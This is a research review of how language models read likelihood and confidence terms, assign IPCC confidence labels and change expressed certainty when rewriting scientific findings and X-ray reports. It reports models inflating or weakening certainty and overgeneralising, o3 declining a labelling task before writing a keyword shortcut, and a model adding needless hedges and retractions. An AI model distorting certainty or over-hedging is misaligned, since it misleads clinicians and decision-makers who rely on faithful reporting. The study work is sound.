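Language had a larger effect on some expressions. When the researchers translated the neutral sentences into Chinese, the median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points in both GPT models. For "we doubt", it moved by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5. Translation may account for some of this shift, because the common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect". Baidu's ERNIE-4, a model trained mainly on Chinese text, differed from the surveyed people on 12 expressions, but those people had answered in English. Some of these differences could come from the languages rather than the models. An institution that publishes in several languages would still need to measure the defaults in each one.

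### The same word for true and false statements

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the meaning of a likelihood word from the model's opinion of the statement. They wrote sentences of the form "Maria believes it is likely that…" and asked how probable *Maria* thought the statement was. On statements that were impossible to check, such as one about the number of pets Maria's boss has, seven of ten models agreed with the typical human answer better than individual people did.

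Other statements were common knowledge, half of them true and half false. Whether a statement was true should not have affected the answer, since the question was about Maria. But the six models that had done best gave numbers 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible" the difference was 49.5 points. The effect was much smaller in people. With another 400 statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models again gave higher numbers for true statements, by 6 to 17 points.

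The paper opens with an example that is closer to drafting. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists found something "probable", and asked for headlines. One headline said scientists "conclude" that human activity is the main driver of climate change. The other said a study "suggests" a "possible link" between early vaccination and autism. The first headline overstates the certainty in its passage and the second blurs it, although many people would welcome the second because the vaccine claim is false.

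These models are now old, and Petridis and colleagues deliberately left statements out of their prompts, so their results can't show whether newer models have the same bias. If they do, a model would tend to strengthen an IPCC finding that agrees with most of its training text and weaken an intelligence judgment that goes against the accepted view.

The same phrase can imply very different probabilities for different events. In *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, GPT-4 interpreted "low risk" as an 85% probability when the event was an investment gaining value and 10% when it was a headache as a side effect. Both readings are sensible, which is a good reason to keep the phrase off any official scale.

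### The defaults against the official bands

Human ratings and the complementarity gaps together give a rough estimate of the average defaults in the 19-model test. Duan, Liu and colleagues' *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compiled ratings of 115 expressions from earlier studies, in which people put "likely" at 65.5% and "very likely" at 85.3%. People in the 123-person survey put "likely" at 70%. The estimates below add the models' upward shift to these human values, with less than half of it on the positive word. They assume that people in the different studies meant about the same thing by these words, so differences of a few points mean little.

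| Term | Default meaning | Against the IPCC band | Against the ICD 203 band |
|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | about 85–88% (19 models, estimate) | below 90–100% | inside 80–95% |
| likely | about 66–75% (19 models, estimate) | inside 66–100%, near the bottom | inside 55–80% |
| likely | about 80–85% (GPT-4) | inside | at the upper limit or above it |
| even chance | about 50% (19 models) | inside 33–66% | inside 45–55% |
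| unlikely | about 20–30% (19 models, estimate) | inside 0–33% | inside 20–45%, near the bottom |
| unlikely | 10% or 30% (GPT-4) | inside | below at 10%, inside at 30% |
| very unlikely | about 8–10% (19 models, estimate) | inside 0–10%, near the top | inside 5–20% |

Tang and colleagues report how far GPT-4's value for "unlikely" is from the survey median of 20%, but not whether it is higher or lower, so the value could be either of two numbers.

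Among the terms on the IPCC scale, "very likely" is the one where models' usage departs most clearly from the official definition. The average model, like the average reader, seems to use it for a probability below the IPCC's minimum of 90%. A model that turned an IPCC "very likely" into "about 87%" would understate the finding, and one that described an 87% result as "very likely" would overstate it.

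GPT-4's high default for "likely" is well above the lower edge of the IPCC's band, but it is at or above the top of the American band and exceeds the British limit of about 75%. For "highly likely", GPT-4's median was 90%, the top of the British band. Its use of "almost certain" may fall short of the 95% minimum in ICD 203, since people in the ratings that Duan and colleagues compiled averaged 92% and GPT-4's answers closely resembled those of the people surveyed. "Possible" has no band on any of the three scales, so a model that uses it for an even chance is not using a standardized term.

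A model's default number can mislead readers even when it falls inside the right band. If a model rewrites an IPCC "likely" as "about a 70% chance", the figure is within the band but more precise than the IPCC's original statement.

Duan and colleagues also give a much lower figure for GPT-4o, 0.355 for "very likely". They had the model answer science questions using uncertainty words, then fitted a number to each word so that the numbers best predicted which answers were correct. The figure therefore describes the model's calibration, though it is easy to mistake for the meaning the model gives the word by default. It isn't a plain accuracy rate either, since "likely" has a value of exactly 0 and "absolutely certain" exactly 1, apparently the two ends of a rescaled range.

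### Models with a scale in front of them

All of these numbers are defaults, which models use when the prompt doesn't define the terms, but an agency could paste in its own table of definitions. There appears to be no published test of whether models apply an institution's definitions when given them.

Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 twenty measured heights and asked it to complete a sentence about whether the next one would be below 99, with five choices from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". Twelve of the twenty heights (60%) were below 99, so the correct choice was "maybe", which the researchers had assigned the range from 41% to 61%. GPT-4 was not shown the ranges and was given only the order of the choices, from most to least likely. It did better than random guessing but fell well short of a perfect score. It chose the correct word somewhat more often when the prompt told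 it to compute the probability first.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that ties a model's confidence to a fixed list of phrases, but the list comes from a meta-analysis of everyday usage rather than an official standard. In medicine, the European Commission recommends that "rare" on a drug label mean up to 1 in 1,000 people. Models tend to amplify lay misunderstandings of such words, according to Vanderbilt Health. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* reports experiments that put simulated patient questions to four chatbots in March 2025 and again measured default interpretations of such terms.

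The missing test would be easy to run. Researchers could give a model each of the three official tables in turn and ask which term fits a 40% chance, then an 85% chance. The correct terms differ between institutions, so a model that gave the same term for the same probability under all three tables would not be following them.

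## Whether models can assign the IPCC's confidence levels

No formula converts the IPCC's ratings of evidence and agreement into a confidence level, so a drafting tool can't look one up in a table, as it can the likelihood term for a known probability. A tool that condenses a finished report can copy the report's label, but one that drafts a new conclusion, or merges two findings with different labels, has to choose one. Researchers have tested this mainly by hiding the label on a published finding and having a model predict it.

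### Guessing from the sentence alone

The first large test was *ClimateX*, which collected 8,094 sentences from the three working-group reports of the IPCC's sixth assessment, each ending in a confidence level in parentheses. It used four labels because "very low" hardly ever appears in the final reports. In June 2023 it gave 300 of the statements to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Cohere's Command-XL and asked for the missing label. The models saw each sentence without any of the evidence behind it.

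GPT-4 chose the right label 44.3% of the time, and 47.0% when the prompt included four solved examples, one for each label. Three people without climate expertise scored 36.3%. Random guessing gives 25%, a weak baseline because always choosing the most common label would score higher unless all four were equally common.

The researchers also scored the labels from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high" to measure whether the models erred high or low. All three models rated low- and medium-confidence statements too high on average, but this isn't enough to show overconfidence. Random guesses would average 1.5, which is too high for the bottom two labels and too low for the top two. The average over all statements is a better measure of overconfidence. GPT-4 with examples was 0.08 of a level above the experts, GPT-3.5 was slightly below them, and Command-XL was about 0.7 of a level above.

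The GPT models' main weakness was in telling the confidence levels apart. When the experts' label rose by one level, GPT-4's average rating rose by about a third of a level. Overconfidence or guessing toward the middle could each inflate a low-confidence finding to "medium", and the cause makes little difference to a reader.

Newer models improved on this slowly. *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four later GPT models on the same dataset. GPT-4.5-preview did better than its predecessors, but the highest accuracy was 51.33%.

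### Supplying the evidence

These tests asked models to assign a confidence level from a single sentence, which IPCC authors don't do. *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?* (Lu, 2025) came closer to the real task. Lu looked for report sections of at least three paragraphs that closed with a phrase such as "in summary" or "to conclude", and treated the closing paragraph as the conclusion and the text before it as the evidence. This produced 612 pairs, in which the evidence averaged 1,654 tokens and the conclusion 62.

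Lu masked the label in each conclusion and asked models to choose "low", "medium" or "high" under three conditions:

- With the evidence and no examples, the model saw the passage and the masked conclusion, and the prompt told it to use nothing else.
- With the evidence and examples, it also saw three solved cases, one for each label.
- With the reference only, it saw the conclusion, the name of the report and the section heading. This was the control for memorization. A model that does as well here as it does with the evidence must be getting its answers from somewhere else, such as a memory of the published report.

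Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The third, GPT-4o, answered immediately. The table gives their accuracy.

| Model | Evidence, no examples | Evidence, three examples | Reference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 65% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 65% | 63% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 57% | 41% |
| Always answering "high" | 55% | 55% | 55% |

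DeepSeek-R1 leads GPT-4o by 8 points in the first column, which is the advantage Lu reports for reasoning models. It also leads by 8 points on macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally, however common each is.

Lu concludes from the drop in the last column that the models were mostly evaluating evidence, not remembering labels. That is a fair reading for GPT-4o, which lost 17 points, but the reasoning models lost only 7 to 9. Without evidence, their accuracy was only two or three points better than answering "high" every time, though Lu describes it as "substantially above" the baselines. That description does fit their macro-F1 scores, which were 0.54 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.60 for o3-mini, compared with 0.24 for always answering "high". These two models could sort statements into levels fairly well without being shown any evidence.

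The gap between the models also fits poorly with Lu's interpretation. The reasoning models led GPT-4o by 16 or 17 points without evidence and by 7 or 8 with it. If their advantage came from weighing evidence better, it should have grown when the models were given evidence.

### One statement on the grid

One example of the choice is Lu's passage on sudden stratospheric warmings, which are spells of unusually high temperatures in the high-latitude stratosphere that last days to weeks. According to the passage, climate models that resolve the stratosphere reproduce the observed frequency of one form of these events on average, though individual models have a wide range of biases, and some studies find more warmings as greenhouse gases increase.

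An invented conclusion, with its confidence label masked, might read, "Rising greenhouse gas concentrations will make sudden stratospheric warmings more frequent." The IPCC's grid has two axes, evidence and agreement. There are several studies, but they appear to rely on the same type of evidence, simulations, and the climate models' biases reduce its quality. An author could defend rating the evidence either "limited" or "medium". If only some studies find an increase, others presumably don't, so agreement is low.

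An author team would probably assign low confidence to a finding with medium evidence and low agreement, but would assign no confidence level to one with limited evidence and low agreement. A real drafting tool would need to be able to omit the level in the second case. Lu's models couldn't, because the prompt offered only three labels and the dataset contains only findings that had received one.

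The same passage could support a higher label, perhaps medium confidence, for a much weaker claim such as "On average, these models reproduce the observed frequency of vortex splits." When evidence is weak, authors can lower the label or narrow the claim, and sometimes they do both. Lu quotes an IPCC sentence that assigns high confidence to a rise and later fall of aerosols in ice cores influenced by northern mid-latitude emissions, but low confidence to observations of systematic changes in other parts of the world.

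In Lu's second task, models had to choose both the claim and its confidence level. Each model received the evidence and one solved example, then wrote a one-paragraph conclusion that included confidence levels where appropriate. DeepSeek-R1's conclusions overlapped a little more with the IPCC's wording than the others' did (0.22 against 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1), but o3-mini was no better than GPT-4o.

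GPT-4o then graded all three sets of conclusions, including its own, on how well the confidence levels fitted the passage. The averages were between 4.87 and 4.98 out of 5, although the models had failed to restore the IPCC's label in more than a third of cases. The grading prompt included the passage and the model's conclusion but apparently not the IPCC's own conclusion, so GPT-4o could give high marks to any level that looked reasonable. Word overlap is no better as a check, because a wrong "high" counts as one mismatched word among dozens.

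Lu writes that the models' summaries are much worse than experts' summaries, but doesn't report a score for the experts' conclusions. The most important comparison for drafting, between the labels in freely written conclusions and the labels the IPCC chose, is still missing.

### When longer reasoning made things worse

The ClimateX group later tested newer models on its 300 statements and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about reasoning. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model without a search engine, at 48.7%. They then varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning before it answered.

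With no reasoning, Flash was right 41.7% of the time. A reasoning budget of 64 to 192 tokens, about a paragraph, raised this to a peak of 45.0%. Accuracy then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget of 24,576. The model's average overestimate of the experts' confidence grew from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% at 384 tokens. Lacombe and colleagues call this worse calibration, though they mean distance from the experts' labels, not a mismatch between stated probabilities and events.

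A repeat of the experiment used 1,053 chemicals and other exposures classified by the International Agency for Research on Cancer. The agency grades the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, with categories such as "probably carcinogenic" and "possibly carcinogenic". Flash matched the agency's category 66.9% of the time without reasoning and 62.4% once it began to reason. Its overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

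The rise in overconfidence is better supported than the accuracy curve for the IPCC statements, since it appeared in both datasets. With 300 statements, sampling error is about five or six points in either direction, so the early accuracy gain of 3.3 points (ten statements) could easily be chance. The paper's claim that more reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration is also too strong for one model whose accuracy fell and then recovered. The dip in the middle of the range might have occurred because a limit of a few hundred tokens cut longer chains of reasoning short.

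The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they set up different tasks.

| | Lu | *Don't Think Twice* |
|---|---|---|
| What the model saw | A masked conclusion and, except in the control, its evidence | One sentence |
| Labels | Low, medium, high | Low, medium, high, very high |
| What varied | The model | The reasoning budget of one model |
| Measures | Accuracy and macro-F1 | Accuracy and average overestimate |
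| Amount of reasoning | o3-mini at medium effort, DeepSeek-R1 with no stated limit | 0 to 24,576 tokens |

A model given a passage can use extra steps to count studies and compare their findings. If it has only a sentence, it has nothing new to examine and may use the steps to think of reasons the sentence is true, which would raise its confidence. Lacombe and colleagues suspect something similar, and mention spurious rationales and circular reasoning.

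The measures also differ. Lu's scores don't show whether the errors ran high or low, so the reasoning models could have been both more accurate than GPT-4o and more overconfident. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also differ in training and in much else, so Lu's 8-point difference can't be credited to reasoning alone. Running one model on Lu's pairs at several reasoning budgets would resolve most of these questions.

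### Memory and wording as alternative explanations

A model that remembers a published sentence can restore its confidence label without judging anything, and the IPCC's reports are public and widely quoted online. *ClimateX* found a sign of this in 2023. The IPCC published its physical science report in 2021, before GPT-3.5's training cutoff, and its impacts and mitigation reports in 2022, after the cutoff. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's average rating rose by 0.44 of a level for each one-level increase in the experts' labels on the first report, but by only 0.19 on the other two.

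*ClimateX* takes this as a strong hint of recall, but also notes that the reports cover different subjects. A third possibility is that authors label findings on impacts and mitigation less consistently, which would make those labels harder to predict even for a model that has memorized nothing. In the survey by Kause and colleagues, social scientists reported following the confidence rules less often than physical scientists did.

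Lu's control addresses memory more directly but, as Lu concedes, can't rule it out. The evidence passages come from the same published reports as the conclusions. A model might fail to recall a label when given only a sentence and a heading, but recall it when given 1,654 tokens of the surrounding text, which would look the same as weighing the evidence.

The wording of a statement can also reveal its confidence level, as an unplanned result in *Don't Think Twice* shows. When Lacombe and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 all 300 statements in one file, it declined to label them individually. After repeated prompting, it wrote a short program that assigned "high" to sentences containing "very likely", "medium" to those with "suggest" and "low" to those with "unlikely". The program scored 40.7%, higher than the non-experts and close to GPT-4o's 44.0%.

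The last rule confuses likelihood with confidence, since authors can be highly confident that something is unlikely. Such a program can still score nearly as well as a large language model on this test, so a score in the forties is weak evidence that a model understands the two scales.

Lacombe and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large, a small language model from 2019, on the ClimateX statements outside the test set. It scored 53.7%, higher than any of the large models scored without search. RoBERTa is older than the reports, so its original training data can't have included them. It must have learned which topics and phrases tend to go with which label, perhaps helped by findings that the reports repeat in their chapters and summaries.

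Access to a search engine raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 48.7% to 89.3% and Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models mostly lack the right evidence, not the ability to reason about it. But the test sentences come from reports that print the label right after each sentence. The paper describes no step to keep those reports out of the search results, so the models may simply have found the answers.

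A tool that summarizes published findings should look up the printed label, and the 89% result is encouraging for that use. It is not evidence that the tool could label a finding nobody has assessed yet.

### Asking the model to act as a climate scientist

The prompt can also push a model's confidence up. In *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, Tamang asked several GPT models how confident they were in statements about climate impacts from the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report, first directly and then with the models playing a climate scientist. The models generally gave higher ratings than the IPCC had, and the gap widened when they played the scientist. The study is part of a doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong, *CLIMATE IN THE MACHINE*, which also identifies a baseline model that did not overestimate.

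Tamang's post gives no figures, so it is hard to tell whether the typical gap was a tenth of a level or a whole one. "Hotter" is also misleading, because the models rated their confidence in statements the IPCC had already written. A rating of "high" where the IPCC has "medium" means more confidence in the stated impact, not a prediction of a larger one.

The effect of the role is still a useful warning, because people often begin a prompt by telling the model that it is an expert. The prompt in *ClimateX* introduced the model as "a knowledgeable climate science assistant", so some of the overestimation in these tests may come from the instructions.

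Models may also give published science more credit than people do. *Generics in science communication* found that models rated scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did across several fields. It suggests that developers may have trained models to trust scientific sources to limit misinformation. Such training would help a model answer whether the climate is warming, but it would make it harder to decide whether a finding deserves "medium" or "high" confidence.

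### Whether a panel's label is ground truth

All these tests count a model's answer as wrong when it differs from the IPCC's. That is fair by definition when testing whether a model can identify what the IPCC published. It is a weaker test of whether a model can judge how much confidence the evidence deserves, because each label is the considered opinion of one author team, and another team might have chosen differently.

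Nobody seems to have measured how often two qualified teams would assign the same confidence level. Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge that even climate experts might do poorly on their test, and their human baseline consists of three non-experts. Without an expert baseline, the 66% that Lu reports for DeepSeek-R1 is difficult to interpret. The model is almost as good as a second team if qualified teams would agree on 70% of the labels, but far worse if they would agree on 95%.

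The authors also know things that the passage leaves out, because they have read the underlying studies, heard colleagues object to them and answered reviewers' comments. Lu notes that the "evidence" in the dataset is itself a summary in which experts have already interpreted the literature. This makes the model's task easier because much of the weighing is done, but harder because the text may omit the doubts that decided a label. Labels also go out of date, so a model trained on studies from after 2021 might be right to assign a finding higher confidence than its authors did.

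The IPCC's labels are still useful as a reference. They come from a documented procedure, and a model that calls a low-confidence finding "very high" has almost certainly made a mistake. But plain accuracy counts that mistake the same as choosing "high" where the panel chose "medium", a difference over which two experts could disagree. A better evaluation would penalize errors by their distance from the panel's label and separately measure how often the model went too high.

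*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses a newer dataset of 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, each with a description of its evidence and of the assessment authors' reasons for their confidence. It tests whether a model's confidence rises and falls with the assessment's labels, which is more reasonable than requiring an exact match. However, only 13 of the claims are labeled low confidence, so the dataset can show little about the findings that inflated confidence would distort most.

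There appear to be no published results on IPCC labels for models released in 2026. The literature review by Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, still gives an accuracy of about 51%, which comes from Pan and colleagues' study of models that are now well out of date. Current models would very likely score higher, but they have also had more exposure to the sixth assessment and writing about it, so a higher score on the same statements would be weaker evidence that they can assign confidence levels.

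The IPCC's seventh assessment, now in progress, offers a way around the problem. Before a chapter is published, when no model can have seen its confidence labels, researchers could have a model label the draft's conclusions from its evidence sections and have a second group of experts label the same conclusions independently. The experts' agreement with the chapter team would show how well people can do the task, providing the baseline that the model's score has lacked.

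## What happens to expressed certainty when models rewrite science

A model that rewrites a published finding only has to keep the certainty the source already expresses. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models do this with scientific findings and radiology reports. Belem also led the 2024 study of how models interpret "likely" in true and false statements.

In one example, a radiologist's chest X-ray report gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. When Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the sentence, it named the disease as the cause. A doctor who saw only the paraphrase might start treating the disease.

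### Measuring a change in certainty

Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original text x₀ and a model's version x₁, the change is

δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀)

If δ is positive, the model has inflated the claim, and if δ is negative, it has weakened it. Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero:

CD = (rewrites with δ ≠ 0) ÷ (all rewrites)

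CD counts changes regardless of their size. A model that turned every "may" into "is" would score 100%, and one that made every claim only slightly firmer could too.

c(x) is difficult to estimate. Belem and colleagues first tried classifiers that score one text at a time, but these gave almost everything a high score. One classifier rated a sentence beginning "These findings suggested" at 0.997 and a version with "strongly support" at 0.999. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4-mini directly compare the two texts, which were labeled only A and B. The model reasoned in writing about which text stated its main finding more confidently, then chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.

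Models sometimes favor a text because of its position, so the researchers asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. If both answers picked the same text but differed in strength, the researchers kept the weaker answer. If the answers conflicted, the researchers counted a tie. The answers conflicted for 7% to 13% of the paraphrased findings and 10% to 18% of the news rewrites.

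They then compared the model judge with 129 people, who each rated 20 pairs from a set of 240. The people agreed with one another only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's ratings correlated with the group average at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The judge is therefore a better guide to average opinion than one person is, which makes it useful for comparing models, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether a particular sentence has changed.

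In a smaller test, an early version of the judge caught 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases. On 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it reported nine increases and four decreases. Some of those changes may have been real, since models had written the second texts. Still, a CD of around 13% could be mostly noise, and that noise may be slightly biased toward increases.

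### Results for single sentences

Five models paraphrased 397 one-sentence scientific findings from published papers and also rewrote each one as a *New York Times* journalist would. For the medical material, the models paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and simplified them for patients. Half of these sentences were chosen for their uncertain wording. The last two columns below show the ratio of times a model inflated certainty to times it weakened it.

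| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Inflated per weakened, findings | Inflated per weakened, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
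| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In both scientific findings and X-ray sentences, three of the five models inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened it. GPT-5.4-nano inflated and weakened certainty about equally often in scientific findings, but in X-ray sentences it inflated certainty much more often than it weakened it. Llama did both equally often in findings and weakened X-ray sentences more often than it strengthened them.

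News rewriting changed certainty most. In a paper's sentence about a treatment that regrows tissue, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced "provide evidence" with "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4-nano kept "provide evidence". The same judge found a change in only 23.9% of people's news versions of these findings. That comparison isn't controlled, because the human writers weren't told to rewrite a single isolated sentence and may have had other context.

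The most tentative findings changed most often. In the least certain quarter of the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4-nano inflated the certainty of 50% to 75% of the sentences. In the most certain quarter, models weakened 20% to 50%. Some inflation of very cautious sentences and some weakening of very confident ones is expected, because neither has much room to move the other way. That limit is the same at both ends, so it doesn't explain why inflation was more common than weakening.

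Belem and colleagues suggest that X-ray sentences changed less because models have no information about the individual patient, whereas general scientific claims resemble sentences in their training data. A simpler explanation is that the prompts differed. The researchers told models to avoid copying phrases from the source when paraphrasing findings, but not when paraphrasing X-ray sentences. The simplification prompt even included an instruction not to add interpretations. A model that may not reuse "suggests" has to use another verb, and many alternatives are stronger. For the same reason, "put this in your own words" is a bad instruction for any text with a defined vocabulary.

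### How big the changes were

Most of the changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs the judge rated clearly different, the CD for news rewrites fell from 44–75% to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still inflated certainty more often than they weakened it. The paper's abstract reports distortion in "up to 75%" of outputs, but the lower range is probably closer to what an ordinary reader would notice.

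A second evaluator, an older type of classifier, also gave lower figures, detecting changes in certainty in 25% to 36% of paraphrased findings and 29% to 42% of news rewrites. In earlier checks, this classifier had detected decreases in certainty well and increases poorly. Even so, it found more increases than decreases in the news rewrites of all five models. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, because the classifier's weakness should have biased the result toward decreases.

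Shortening explains only part of the inflation in certainty. Hedges are easy to cut, but several models still raised the certainty of about half of the news rewrites that stayed within one word of the original length.

### Larger models, repeated rewriting and whole abstracts

Larger models didn't reliably do better. The table gives the results for news rewriting, with the last column calculated from the other two.

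| Model | Certainty changed | Inflated | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

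In the Claude family, the larger models inflated certainty less often than the smallest one and weakened it about as often. The full GPT-5.4 weakened certainty twice as often as it inflated it. Belem and colleagues' conclusion that models have "a general bias toward inflating expressed certainty" is too broad for these figures, although GPT-5.4 did mostly inflate certainty on X-ray paraphrases (16.2% inflated out of 19.0% changed).

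Documents often pass through more than one rewrite, so the researchers had models paraphrase their own output five times and compared each version with the original. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. For X-ray sentences, inflation kept growing while weakening stayed roughly flat for most models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% of sentences after one round and 40% after five. In one chain, a sentence that began with "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) changed to "may be present" and then to "are present". The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the findings, so later rounds had more to remove.

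When models rewrote whole documents, they changed the certainty of a smaller share of claims than when they rewrote single findings, but the changes leaned more strongly toward greater certainty. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase or summarize 500 abstracts from 2020, and extended the judge to first match each claim with its counterpart in the new text. Between 15% and 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. Even GPT-5.4-nano and Llama, which had raised and lowered certainty about equally often on single findings, raised it more than three times as often as they lowered it. This may be partly because one task was to compress an abstract into one sentence, which leaves little room for qualifications. In whole X-ray reports, only 2% to 5% of the sentences changed in certainty.

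Nobody has checked this version of the judge against human ratings, and matching claims adds another possible source of error. The results for abstracts are therefore less reliable than those for sentences, although summarizing a whole text is closer to how people use these tools.

### Telling the model to keep the certainty

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to preserve certainty. Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one at a time, to the prompts for scientific findings: preserve the semantics of the original, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average CD fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

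The instruction about certainty mainly changed the direction of the errors. Models inflated 26.7% of the paraphrases with the original prompt, 25.8% after the researchers added one instruction, 24.6% after they added a second, and 19.4% after they added the third, which was about certainty. With all three instructions, models weakened 20.7% of the paraphrases, so the two kinds of error were almost equally common.

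Anyone who checked only the average change in certainty would mistake this balance for success. If a model overstates the certainty of 20 sentences in 100, understates it in another 20 and leaves 60 alone, the average change can be close to zero while 40 sentences are wrong. These errors don't cancel out for a minister who reads an overstated sentence when the understated one is in somebody else's briefing.

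Some of the remaining 40% is presumably noise from the judge, and much of it is probably slight. The instruction also didn't specify how to preserve certainty. "Copy every hedge exactly" would be more specific, but it would conflict with the instruction not to copy phrases.

### Claims that become broader

A rewrite can overstate a finding without touching its hedges, by applying it to more people or situations than the researchers studied. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for this. They counted cases where a summary dropped the group a result applied to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a result into a recommendation. In one of their examples, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats in a trial. ChatGPT's summary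 said that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which presents the outcome of one trial as a general fact.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. Among summaries of the same abstracts, 65 to 80 of ChatGPT-4o's contained one, depending on the prompt, as did 76 to 93 of Llama 3.3 70B's. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect.

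Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with the experts who summarize articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations, according to the paper's abstract, but this is based on an odds ratio of 4.85. If 20% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, that ratio would mean about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times the human rate.

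These models are now old, and a summary that broadens a claim may still hedge it. Scope and certainty seem to vary separately. Llama 3.3 70B broadened claims more than any other model here, yet it most often weakened the certainty of X-ray sentences in the tests by Belem and colleagues. Claude models stayed closest to the scope of their sources, but Claude Haiku 4.5 inflated certainty in about half of its news rewrites. An institution that picks a model for its score on one of these measures can't assume the model will do well on the other.

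Broadening matters for standardized terms because a likelihood applies only to the claim its authors assessed. Suppose a report finds that, under high emissions, summer flow in a river will *likely* decline by 2050. A summary that omits "under high emissions" applies the defined term to a claim whose probability nobody estimated. Checking only that every "likely" is still in the text would miss this error.

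Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies made this problem worse. The odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a plain request for a summary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, did better with the instruction. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation.

The two studies also differ in their results on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a broad conclusion at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found 9% to 20% more certainty distortion at 0 than at their usual setting of 1, and most of the additional changes increased certainty. Both results could be right, since they concern different errors, but together they rule out a low temperature as a general fix.

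### Newer models that add doubt

Some recent models write too cautiously when the prompt encourages caution. For *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 pre-ChatGPT computer science papers so that each would hold up under peer review. They then counted qualifications that the original paragraph didn't support. In paragraphs analyzing results, the originals had 0.04 of these per 100 words and GPT-6 Astra's revisions had 1.30. Across all the paragraphs, GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none.

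Two PhD students checked a sample of GPT-6 Astra's revisions, made in response to a similar prompt, against the full papers and found most of the retractions justified. They also examined 60 qualifications added by three models, but both judged only 16 warranted and 36 redundant.

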